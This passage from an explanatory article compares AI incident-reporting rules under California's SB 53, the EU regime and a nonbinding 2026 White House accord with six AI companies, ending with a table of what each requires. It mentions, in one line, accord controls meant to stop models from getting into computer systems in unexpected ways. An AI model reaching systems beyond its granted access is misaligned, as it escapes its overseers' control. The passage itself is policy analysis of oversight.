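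A report can be very short. According to the text of the law on CounselStack, a legal database, it must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The reasons an incident qualifies are different from the reasons it happened, so a developer can comply without explaining its cause.

The public may see even less. The bill text published by the law firm Sidley Austin exempts the reports from California's Public Records Act, although the state may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Confidentiality may encourage developers to report more frankly, much as it does for pilots. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary, which could show how common such incidents are but won't let outsiders check a particular account.

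### The commitment to hire outside auditors

Six companies have also made voluntary promises to the US government. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set the first dates. Reuters reported them in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*:

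- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce a process for internal controls, including controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

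The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, so a company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment but no fine. The published commitments don't require an account of any particular incident. They also don't settle whether auditors can choose their own questions, talk to staff freely or publish what they find.

The companies could settle these points when they hire their auditors this month. Their contracts could require the auditor to answer all five questions after any serious incident and to publish the answers, noting anything the company removed. Otherwise, a developer could meet every requirement in the table below without telling the public what it had assumed or who had the duty to prevent the harm.

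| Question | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most capable general-purpose models | California: SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Required | Required | Required, briefly | Not required |
| Why? | Required, through the duty to investigate | Requested by the voluntary code | Not required | Not required |
| Who is responsible? | Not required beyond identifying the provider | Not required beyond identifying the developer | Not required beyond identifying the developer | Not required |
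| What was assumed? | Not required | Not required, though failed safeguards may reveal it | Not required | Not required |
| What could have differed? | Partly, through corrective action | Partly, through corrective measures | Not required | Not required |
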